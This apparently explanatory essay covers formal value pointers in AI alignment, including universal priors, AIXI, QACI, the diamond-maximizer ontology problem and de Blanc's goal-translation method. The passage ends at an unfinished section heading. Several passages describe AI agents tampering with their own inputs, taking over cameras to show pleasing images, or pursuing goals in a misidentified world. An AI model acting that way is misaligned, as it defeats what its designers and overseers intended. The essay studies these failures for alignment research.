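# Do formal definitions of a person's values need exact physics?

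## What is a formal value pointer, and where does physics enter it?

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition that sets an AI's goal by picking out a person, or that person's judgment, without listing what the person values. Typically, one part of the definition identifies a particular human, and the other makes the AI's goal whatever that human would conclude after thinking for a very long time, perhaps with the help of a powerful computer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have worked on precise definitions like this since about 2012. People are physical objects in a universe whose lowest-level laws are not yet fully known, so identifying one seems to require physics. How much physics is needed varies between parts of the definition.

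### Why refer to a person at all

The general strategy is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discusses it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading guide to the book, explains it as specifying a way to specify what we value, rather than specifying the values directly. The AI then does much of the hard intellectual work.

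Writing values down directly is difficult because human values are complicated and nobody has a complete list. A list would also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of Ancient Greeks who build a powerful AI and give it the values of their day, harming every later generation. Individuals change their minds too. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. "Whatever this person would want after hearing the arguments" is therefore a better goal to give a machine on that person's behalf than "revenge on the Capulets", which is a bad goal because it doesn't allow for the change of mind.

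Telling an AI to do what is right is not enough. According to Arbital, the word "right" has to be replaced with an actual computable question. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that is "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He also wrote in the abstract that the construction was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

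A later essay, *The formal goal is a pointer*, argues more boldly for such definitions, claiming that people don't have to know their own values to align an AI with them and only have to point to them strongly enough. The essay assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will end up with a very good model of human values whatever its goal, so it only needs a goal that refers to them. One commenter objected that a single human's reflection may go wrong or turn selfish, and would rather point to a social process that most people could justifiably trust. That is a serious worry about whom to choose, but it doesn't remove the problem of physics, because the definition would still have to locate the people in that process.

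### Hypotheses as programs

Much of the mathematics behind these proposals comes from algorithmic information theory, where a hypothesis about the world is a computer program. A program counts as an explanation of some data if it prints that data when run on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such shortcut, so their complexity is very close to their length.

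In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to assign a probability to every possible string of data before any of it arrives. The result is the universal prior, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *x* is a string of bits, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum runs over every program whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, however long it is. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects this with Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the observations. Counting only the shortest program for each string would give a weight of 2 to the power of minus the string's Kolmogorov complexity.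 *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that the two schemes agree up to a constant factor.

The probability of a given next bit is the prior probability of the string with that bit added, divided by the prior probability of the string so far. Suppose the data are 010101 and, to keep the sum small, that only two programs print anything beginning that way. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. Program B is 13 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only ones. (The lengths are invented, and a real sum would have infinitely many terms.) A has weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, and B has weight 2⁻¹³, or 1/8192. A prints 0 next and has eight times the weight of B, which prints 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is 1, A no longer fits and B holds all the remaining weight.

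A whole universe can be one of these programs if its laws are computable. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable physics, so it interests people who want to define things without knowing the laws of nature. No computer can calculate *M* exactly, but computable functions can approximate it better and better.

Marcus Hutter built an ideal agent on top of this prior in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which appeared in 2000. The agent's name is AIXI. At each step it sends an action *a* to its environment and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, its choice at step *k*, with *m* as the last step, is

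$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all environment programs *q* that would respond to a given series of actions with a given history of observations and rewards. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come. The alternating sums average over the environment's possible responses, and the maxima pick the best action at each step. So AIXI earns the highest expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

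Nobody can build AIXI because it is uncomputable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats as the main difficulty with the framework. Cut-down versions exist, such as AIXItl, which limits how long each program may run. AIXI also requires a choice of universal prior, and under some bad choices it never converges to acting optimally, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

AIXI has no physics in its design and no goal that concerns the world. It only maximizes a number that arrives on an input channel. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* illustrates the problem with this. One character suggests an AI that picks whichever output would make its predicted stimuli look like a nice world, and another replies that such an AI would tamper with its own inputs. A goal meant to serve a person has to refer to something beyond the AI's sensors, and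 in practice that means finding the person.

### Three routes to one person

Christiano's construction fits a program to records of the person. The definition selects "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior," according to a reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?* Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), uses a blob, which is a long string of bits on a real computer, to find our world among all computable worlds and then to find the answer a person there would give to a question. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA, recognizes the person as an agent by the computation that agent runs, regardless of the physical material it runs on.

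### Three places for physics

Physics can enter such a scheme through the wording of the goal, the range of worlds the definition covers, or the AI's own working beliefs. People who argue about whether value pointers "need physics" often have different ones of these in mind.

Physics enters most obviously through a definition's wording. A goal could name "the human whose brain consists of these atoms at these coordinates", but if the universe has no such atoms or coordinates at its lowest level, the phrase might refer to nobody. A definition can avoid such terms. For example, one that fits a program to a person's recorded behavior need not mention neurons or particles, and the reply in *What is paul-boxing?* argues that a brain's physical make-up matters little to predictions about its owner. QACI's mathematics does contain a part about physics, but it is very permissive. In *formalizing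 the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson posit a set of world-states and a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized quantum computer that can run any quantum program. They reason that some input to that machine implements the physics of our universe, and they do not have to specify which one.

Their reasoning assumes that a quantum computer can run our physics. If the real laws did something that no quantum computer can compute, our world would be missing from QACI's hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which a definition or an agent gives any probability. A class that lacks the true world is misspecified, although QACI's infinitely many worlds might still include very close imitations of ours. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the theory behind PreDCA, keeps the class wide in another way, by letting the ontology of physical states (the kinds of things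 a world contains) differ between hypotheses.

The hypothesis class in a definition can differ from that of the AI using it. A definition can include a sum over infinitely many universes without anyone having to compute it. An actual AI is a small part of one universe, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot store an exact model of that world, so the true universe is missing from the agent's hypotheses. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is outside its environment and has unlimited computing power.

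An AI with limited computing works with estimates of what the mathematics defines, and these estimates are separate from the definition itself. For example, pi has a definite digit at decimal position 10¹⁰⁰, and someone who guesses that it is a 7 may be wrong without affecting the digit. Leake gives a more relevant example: across all worlds that start from some simple state and eventually lead to this room, with this boy in it, is he more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle? Taken literally, the question requires the whole history of the universe, but anyone can make a sensible guess.

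So the complaint that QACI is "not computable", which *The formal goal is a pointer* lists among the usual reactions, does not show that the definition refers to the wrong thing. Leake treats "does the formal problem point to the right person in the right world?" and "can an AI find good answers to it?" as separate problems, each to be solved assuming the other is solved, and warns against switching between them mid-argument. Poor estimates can still be dangerous, because an AI with a perfect definition could do great harm before understanding it. Another question in the comments under the essay was how to stop an AI from making a catastrophic mistake when it is confident enough to act but not yet smart enough to understand its values.

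An example shows how the three places differ. In 1780 a clerk finds an unsigned letter in a town archive and tries to find out who wrote it. The clerk believes that burning objects give off phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and has never heard of an electron. The clerk still correctly names the schoolmaster, after comparing the handwriting with other papers and asking who bought that kind of paper. "The person who wrote this letter" referred to the schoolmaster before the search began, and would have done so even if the clerk had given up. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* similarly observes that people can refer to gold without knowing its atomic number, because a description such as "the yellow metal that people have prized throughout history" is enough to identify it.

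Something can go wrong in each place. The clerk's instructions might be to find "the person whose animal spirits moved the pen", referring to a fluid that physicians of the period thought flowed through the nerves. No such fluid exists, so strictly the phrase describes nobody. A human clerk would see what the phrase was for and carry on, but a formula allows for this only if its author writes that in. Or the instructions might be fine, but the clerk considers only people in the parish register, and the writer was a traveler passing through. The clerk then can't find the right name, however carefully they study the handwriting, because the hypothesis class doesn't include the writer. Or the clerk might date the ink by a false theory of how ink fades, and settle on the schoolmaster's late father. Here the false physics leads to a wrong answer, but the question still has a right one, and a better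 theory of ink would lead the clerk to it.

The comparison makes formal definitions look easier than they are in one respect, because the clerk already knows what a letter is, what writing is, and how an original differs from a copy. A mathematical definition has to get all of that from somewhere. In *qaci the problem of blob location causality and*, a set of working notes on QACI, locating a piece of data requires describing how it is stored in the elementary particles of a hard drive or a stick of memory, inside a physical world that some hypothesis runs. Whoever writes the definition need not know those details, but the details have to exist in at least one of the worlds it covers, and some rule has to connect them to the string of bits.

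The question is which of the three places needs true physics, and how accurate the physics there must be. It might require the exact laws, or only an approximation that nobody living inside it could tell from the real thing, or even just a model that predicts people well and leaves out particles.

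## What happens when a goal is written in a physics that turns out to be false?

If designers write an AI's goal in terms of atoms, and the universe turns out to have no atoms at its lowest level, the AI still has to act. Its actions may then have little to do with what the designers wanted. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through the example of a machine that makes diamonds, which leaves human values aside.

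### The diamond maximizer

*Diamond maximizer* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given an unphysically large computer to run on. Diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any atom with six protons. The program's score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. Because the goal is so simple, any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

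Even this definition needed a correction. A commenter, Malcolm Ocean, noticed that an earlier wording specified three carbon neighbors for each atom instead of four. That arrangement makes graphite, so a machine built to that wording would have filled the universe with it instead of diamond.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles that remain once the definition is right. First, nobody may know what diamonds ultimately consist of. Carbon nuclei contain protons and protons contain quarks, but quarks could be made of something else. Second, even a programmer who knew the true physics would have to identify what represents diamonds in the AI's model of the world, which may use a format that no human designed.

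The problem of format already rules out AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs, and the programmers know how to read only those predictions. If AIXI has a webcam, they can interpret the predicted webcam data. A successful program might also contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but they would have no general way to find it. In one of Arbital's examples, the program simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and starts predicting AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, the goal would have to include a way to decode that universe, find the civilization and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilization had already calculated how much diamond exists outside the simulation. The programmers could define the goal in terms of pictures of diamonds instead, but then AIXI would arrange for something to take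 over its webcam and show it those pictures.

One way around this is to allow only hypotheses in a format that the programmers understand. In Arbital's example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, roughly like physicists in 1900. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. The number 6 stands for carbon in all of them, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it bonds to. A short function can then count the 6s in any simulated universe whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

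Classical physics wrongly predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, an error known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. To make the example work, the programmers add special rules until their simulations match everything they have observed. They also give every hypothesis the same bridge rule, the part that says how physical states give rise to an agent's observations. Here, the rule converts the simulated light that falls on the webcam into the webcam's data format. AIXI-atomic runs on a computer with unlimited processing power that nothing else in the universe can damage. For each possible action, it calculates how much diamond every simulated universe would contain, averages the results using its current probabilities as weights, and picks the action with the highest average.

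Then AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments. Classical atoms don't behave like that on their own, but they can form a computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the output to a webcam. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the facts is now that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating a quantum world and controlling what AIXI-atomic sees.

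The giant computer counts as simple because a description of it and its quantum program has a fixed length, whereas patching the classical rules separately for each new experiment makes the hypothesis longer every time. Suppose each patch takes 20 bits and the computer takes 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) After more than 500 experiments, the computer is the shorter explanation, and each further experiment multiplies its advantage in probability by 2²⁰, or about a million.

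AIXI-atomic can now predict quantum experiments as well as any physicist, but its goal still counts 6s, and all the 6s are in the outer world that contains the giant computer. On this hypothesis, a mountain of coal is just data in the computer's memory, so turning it into diamond would add nothing to the count. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer world, which doesn't exist. Arbital's article leaves open what that would look like in practice.

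### Zero probability and indifference

AIXI-atomic's hypothesis class is misspecified, because it gives zero probability to the real world. Widening the class to include quantum worlds does not help if the goal stays the same. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but assigns all of them the same utility.

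Suppose there are two possible worlds, a quantum world like ours and an atomic world with a giant computer in it. The agent can either build diamonds from the carbon around it or try to influence the world outside the computer by sending a signal. In the atomic world, building produces no diamonds made of fundamental atoms, and signaling produces 100 on average. In the quantum world, building produces 50 ordinary diamonds and signaling produces none. The table compares three agents. The second believes in quantum physics, but its utility function returns 5 whatever happens in a quantum world, because there is no fundamental carbon there.

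| Agent | Probability of quantum world | Probability of atomic world | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of signaling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI-atomic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | Signal |
| Believes in quantum physics, constant utility there | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 0 = 4.995 | 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 5.095 | Signal |
| Believes in quantum physics, counts ordinary diamonds | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 × 50 + 0.001 × 0 = 49.95 | 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | Build |

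The same thing happens with any numbers. If *p* is the probability of the atomic world and *c* is the constant utility of the quantum world, the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p\,U_{\text{atomic}}(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The factor *p* shrinks the differences between actions but doesn't change how the actions rank. So if the agent's actions can't change which kind of world it is in, the agent acts as if the atomic world were the only one for any *p* above zero, even one in a billion.

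So an AI can have correct beliefs about physics and still have this fault. Asking the first two agents in the table about quantum mechanics would immediately tell them apart, but watching their behavior would not. A designer has to make sure that the true world is in the hypothesis class and that the goal applies to what happens in that world.

Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics and wouldn't make this particular mistake, but Arbital's article argues that further discoveries may replace quantum fields too, since people have known about them for less than a century. It recommends designs that don't assume anyone knows the fundamental physics. If a design does assume this, the article says its designers should clearly record that the AI's safety depends on it.

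### Rebinding the goal

A jeweler who learns that carbon nuclei contain protons still cares about diamonds, and decides that carbon was nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls the problem of getting an AI to do the same "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it.

A new physics can raise questions that the old goal doesn't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who thought of carbon as an indivisible kind of thing has no view on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and learning more physics won't give them one. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care a lot about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can use the word "person" easily. Once they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts but not others, they have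 to decide how much each part matters. A rule for rebinding "person" would settle this without their input, perhaps without anyone noticing.

An AI in doubt could ask its programmers, but its goal would have to define who they are, which can raise the same problem. If the goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the AI finds only quantum fields, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. The diamond example is therefore relevant to value pointers, which also have to pick out a person. The failure is more dangerous when it extends to the programmers, since a mistake about diamonds might be fixable as long as the AI can still find the people who would correct it.

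Some goals shouldn't survive a change of beliefs. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, gives the example of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. Sometimes the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic theory. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is harmless in one culture is an insult in another. The diamond maximizer faces a change of detail. A value pointer does too, but "what this person would want" also depends heavily on context, which no theory of particles will settle.

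### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with first defining the problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. This goal depends on the movement of atoms, so if the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can't tell which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Unlike AIXI-atomic, this agent accepts the new physics, so it only needs a way to translate its old goal into the new model.

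His method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent senses something that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The agent's possible actions and sensations stay the same when its model changes.

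The agent has a utility for every state of its old model, *O*₀, and needs one for every state of its new model, *O*₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if a new state corresponds to a good old state with probability 0.7 and a worthless one with probability 0.3, it gets 70% of the good state's utility.

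The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. It should match identical structures perfectly and nearly identical ones closely. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new states, which need not be an exact inverse. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model would have predicted directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensations.

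De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He chooses the pair of maps that makes the total mismatch as small as possible. The sensor terms in his printed formula contain an extra matrix that doesn't fit the dimensions, but following his description in words, the total is

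$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The first two terms measure how well the old model can stand in for the new one, and the last two measure the reverse.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. A computer search started from random maps and improved them step by step. The table gives the map φ from the best of ten runs, with places numbered from the left.

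| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) | 1 |
| Second | Second | 1 |
| Third | Second or third | 0.503 for the second, 0.496 for the third |
| Fourth | Third | 1 |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) | 1 |

Each end of the old corridor maps to the same end of the new, longer one, and only the new middle place has no clear counterpart. Since only the old right-hand end had any utility, the new right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0. The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

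The translation is less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from the second of the five places to the third. In the old model, the same move goes from the second of four places to the third. Translating that result back with De Blanc's φ⁻¹ gives a probability of 0.715 to the fourth of the five places and 0.283 to the third, which is the correct one. He says that translating from either model to the other and back nearly preserves the original information, but the middle of the five places returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. This doesn't affect his agent because its goal is at an end, which it can sense directly and can reach by moving right until it stops. If its goal were to stand second from the left, the agent would give full utility to the second place and about half to the third.

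De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for work on the subject. He calls it ad hoc and says that it applies only to a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when the world changes continuously. He suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values after a change of worldview, since an AI that serves human values may need to do something similar.

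He expected the programmer to write the goal for one model, and an automatic procedure to translate it to all the agent's other possible models before anyone switched the agent on. This also limits the method, because the programmer must be able to specify the whole family of models in advance, and a physics that nobody has thought of might not be in it.

### Changes of representation come first

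An AI can run into this problem without discovering new physics. Any real AI will have too little computing power to model the world atom by atom. It would model wings when designing an airplane, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when designing a reactor. As it learns, it will find more efficient ways to represent things it already knows about. According to Arbital, a computational discovery that changes the best way to represent diamonds is likely to come much earlier than a physical discovery that changes the AI's view of what diamonds are made of.

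A goal can break when an AI changes how it represents the world, even if its physics stays the same. Suppose an AI starts out with a separate entry for each carbon atom, and its goal counts those entries. Later it saves memory by storing a whole crystal as a shape, a size and a material. It may know more about diamonds than before, but its goal function no longer finds any carbon atoms to count. A guarantee that today's physics is final would not have helped. Arbital's suggested remedies, hypotheses in a readable causal language and maps with several levels of detail, are mainly ways to keep finding the right object when the model changes.

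In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers either designed a system's representations themselves or kept control of its settings and tested it. This is less reassuring for systems, such as large language models, that learn their own representations from data.

### Goals that start from perceptions

The diamond maximizer fails because its designers define what they want within a particular model of the world. A commenter on Arbital's article, apparently Christiano, objects that no serious proposal for indirect specification works like this. The proposals define an AI's behavior directly in terms of its perceptions and don't try to pick out a programmer in the AI's ontology. If the AI's physics changes, it can relearn what a programmer is by the same process it used the first time. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will shift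 along with its beliefs about physics, and even help to inform them. The commenter considers goals written into a hard-coded ontology clearly unsatisfactory for other reasons.

In a follow-up six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. The problem now looked to the commenter like an artifact of the example, since diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. The commenter added that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as de Blanc's institute was later called, fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that nobody had written it up publicly. But the commenter conceded that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem. Christiano also commented under his own name on Yudkowsky's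 page and doubted that making diamonds was much easier than the problem people really care about.

The objection seems right about hard-coded ontologies, and it may apply more broadly than stated. Suppose AIXI-atomic keeps its false physics, but its diamond goal is replaced with "do what the person who typed these messages would want". Quantum evidence still convinces it that it is watching a simulation inside a giant computer. On that hypothesis, a simulated person is typing the messages. Helping the simulated person takes the same actions as helping the real one, so the AI still does what its designers wanted even though it is wrong about what the universe consists of.

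That result depends on how the AI gets from the messages to the person. Under the AI's hypothesis, the giant computer also causes the messages, so a rule that looked for a cause made of fundamental atoms would choose the computer. Correcting the physics would rule out the giant computer, but a typed message would still have many causes, including an electrical signal, a keyboard, some fingers, a brain, and perhaps a manager who told the typist what to write. People know which of these "the person who typed it" means, and so does an AI that has learned English, but a formal goal still has to direct the AI to use that knowledge. If the knowledge is somewhere in a learned model, the designers have to find it, which is the same obstacle that stopped AIXI from counting diamonds.

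The phrase "in terms of perceptions" can also mean that a goal is only about perceptions. No change of physics can make such a goal undefined, but de Blanc rejects it because, like AIXI's goal, it gives the AI a reason to tamper with its inputs. Ten years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the same danger in machine learning. If developers train a model to predict what cameras will show and then search for actions that lead to futures that look good, some of those actions may make the cameras show happy people even if the people aren't happy. So perceptions are useful to a value pointer only as evidence about the person.

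Designers who use perceptions as evidence must choose how closely to tie the goal to particular sensors. Arbital's article notes that if the goal identifies the programmers through one particular webcam, it depends on that webcam, which the AI may need to replace. A more general description of the programmers would survive the replacement, but it has to say what a programmer is, so the ontology problem can return.

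A value pointer can avoid some of this by starting from data that already exist. If a definition contains a fixed string of bits, such as a record of what someone wrote last year, the AI can't improve its score by tampering with a camera, because nothing it does will change the string. Orthogonal, Leake's research organization, also claims that data are easier to point at than diamonds. But the definition still needs a general rule for getting from the string to the person. Christiano's rule, which picks the simplest program that reproduces the record, works only if that program behaves like the person who produced the data.

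## Can a universal prior stand in for knowledge of the laws?

Christiano's 2012 formalization uses a universal prior to model a person from records they produced, taking the shortest program that reproduces the records as the model. This doesn't require anyone to write down the laws of nature. But the shortest program may contain those laws anyway, and then what the definition refers to depends on physics, even though the definition never mentions it.

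### From records to a program

The construction has two main parts, which the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* calls H and T. H is a mathematical description of a particular human brain, and T is a computer with unlimited power. The definition lets the person described by H use T for as long as they like, and the final number they produce is the AI's utility. The person would probably begin by using T to create pleasant surroundings and some company, perhaps copies of themselves, before considering what the AI should do.

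T requires no physics. According to a reply in the same discussion, a Turing machine with an input tape, or a version of Python with unlimited memory, would be enough to define it. Both are mathematical objects that would be the same in any universe. H is harder to define because it has to be a real person. One commenter describes it as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains some neuroimaging data. *What is paul-boxing?* describes a version in which the data are the inputs and outputs of a box with a human inside.

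Suppose that the records consist of inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the person's responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Leaving out refinements, the search is for

$$H = \arg\min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p,\,x_1 \ldots x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i \le n\}$$

Here *U* is again the universal machine, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p*. The program receives every input up to the current one, because people remember earlier questions. Once the search finds *p*, the definition can run it on inputs the person never received, such as the output of T.

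People are too variable for an exact match to be a sensible requirement. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, handles a similar problem in physics by letting a theory assign probabilities and adding |log₂ *P*| bits to its length, where *P* is the probability it gave to what happened. For a program that gives each of 1,000 recorded replies a probability of 1/8, this adds 3,000 bits. For one that gives each reply a probability of 1/2, it adds only 1,000, so the second program's total length is shorter if its code is less than 2,000 bits longer.

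### The universe as the shortest program

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described a problem with using simplicity this way. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behavior may consist mostly of that description. It would be a program that simulates physics from the beginning of time, locates the person, and outputs what the person does, with no separate model of the person.

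*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares several programs that predict what someone will type next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes far more computation, but the universal prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time. The state of the Earth at any one moment is extremely complicated, whereas the universe may have started in a very simple state. The program that simulates the universe may therefore be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, even after adding the code that finds the right person.

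*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* divides the length of such a program into three parts:

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{starting conditions} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer} \mid \ldots)$$

Each *K* is a Kolmogorov complexity, and the vertical bar means "given". Hutter has made rough estimates for some of these. He guesses that a simple program for the known laws would need about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be only a tenth as long. For the pointer, he numbers all the stars that have ever existed in order of creation. Picking out the Sun then takes about 75 bits, picking out the Earth from eight planets takes another 3, and picking out one human from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111.

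That total is too low for a value pointer. A number on a list of stars is useful only to a program that can already identify stars, and the same goes for planets and people. Coordinates avoid the need for lists, and it takes only about 820 bits to specify a position anywhere in the visible universe and a moment in its history, to the finest scale that physicists consider meaningful. But the program also needs a bridge rule to turn the physical state at that position into a person's reply in the format of the records. In the thread *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a commenter who is evidently Christiano argues that this takes a great deal of code. The data might consist of the magnetization of part of a hard drive that is moving at high speed, and no simple rule for reading a simulation would happen to output that.

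The table compares a universe program with a direct model of the person's brain. All the figures are illustrative. The figure for the laws is within Hutter's range, and the figures for the bridge rule and the brain are guesses.

| Part of the program | Universe program (bits) | Direct brain model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 100,000 | 0 |
| Starting conditions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Address | 1,000 | 0 |
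| Bridge rule | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The person's brain | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1,102,000** | **1,000,000,000** |

On these figures, the universe program is about 900 times shorter than the brain model, and since each extra bit halves a program's weight, the brain model has practically no weight. Making the bridge rule a hundred times longer wouldn't change this. The laws make up less than a tenth of the universe program, so they hardly affect the result.

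### Quantum branching

The table assumes that the laws and the starting conditions determine everything that happens, but quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, so a short program can generate all the branches. The address must then specify the branch as well as the place. Even the positions of galaxies probably result from random quantum fluctuations in the early universe, so the same coordinates would point to the Earth in some branches and to empty space in others.

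Hutter gives an extreme example of how long an address can become. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe. A tiny program can print this string, but specifying the address where our universe begins takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly.

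Quantum branching is less extreme, because the program doesn't have to specify every random event in history. The length of the address depends on the total probability of all branches that would produce the same records. An atom's decay in a distant galaxy adds nothing to the address if it doesn't affect the records. The address must still specify the accidents that the records depend on, such as which of their parents' genes the person inherited and much of what happened to them afterwards.

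The direct model has to include many of the same accidents, since they shaped the person's brain. Suppose 900 million of its billion bits describe such accidents, and the other 100 million describe regular features of brains, which the laws would generate by themselves. The universe program may also have to specify accidents that the brain model can leave out, such as those that led humans to evolve. The next table, also illustrative, uses a low and a high figure for these extra accidents.

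| Part of the program | Universe program, few other accidents (million bits) | Universe program, many other accidents (million bits) | Direct brain model (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, starting conditions, coordinates and bridge rule | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Accidents that shaped the person | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Other accidents | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Regular features of the brain | 0 | 0 | 100 |
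| **Total** | **902.1** | **1,901.1** | **1,000** |

The universe program is shorter only if the other accidents take up less than about 99 million bits, and nobody has a good estimate of how many bits they take up.

Quantum events may only appear random. Hutter reports an argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that a small program generates all the apparent randomness in physics. If so, the shortest program for the universe would include that small program, specifying the branch would take almost no extra information, and the first table would be roughly right. People can write the definition without knowing whether Schmidhuber is right, but it may refer to a simulated universe if he is and to a model of a brain if he isn't. What the definition refers to can therefore depend on an unsettled question about fundamental physics.

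### Charging for running time

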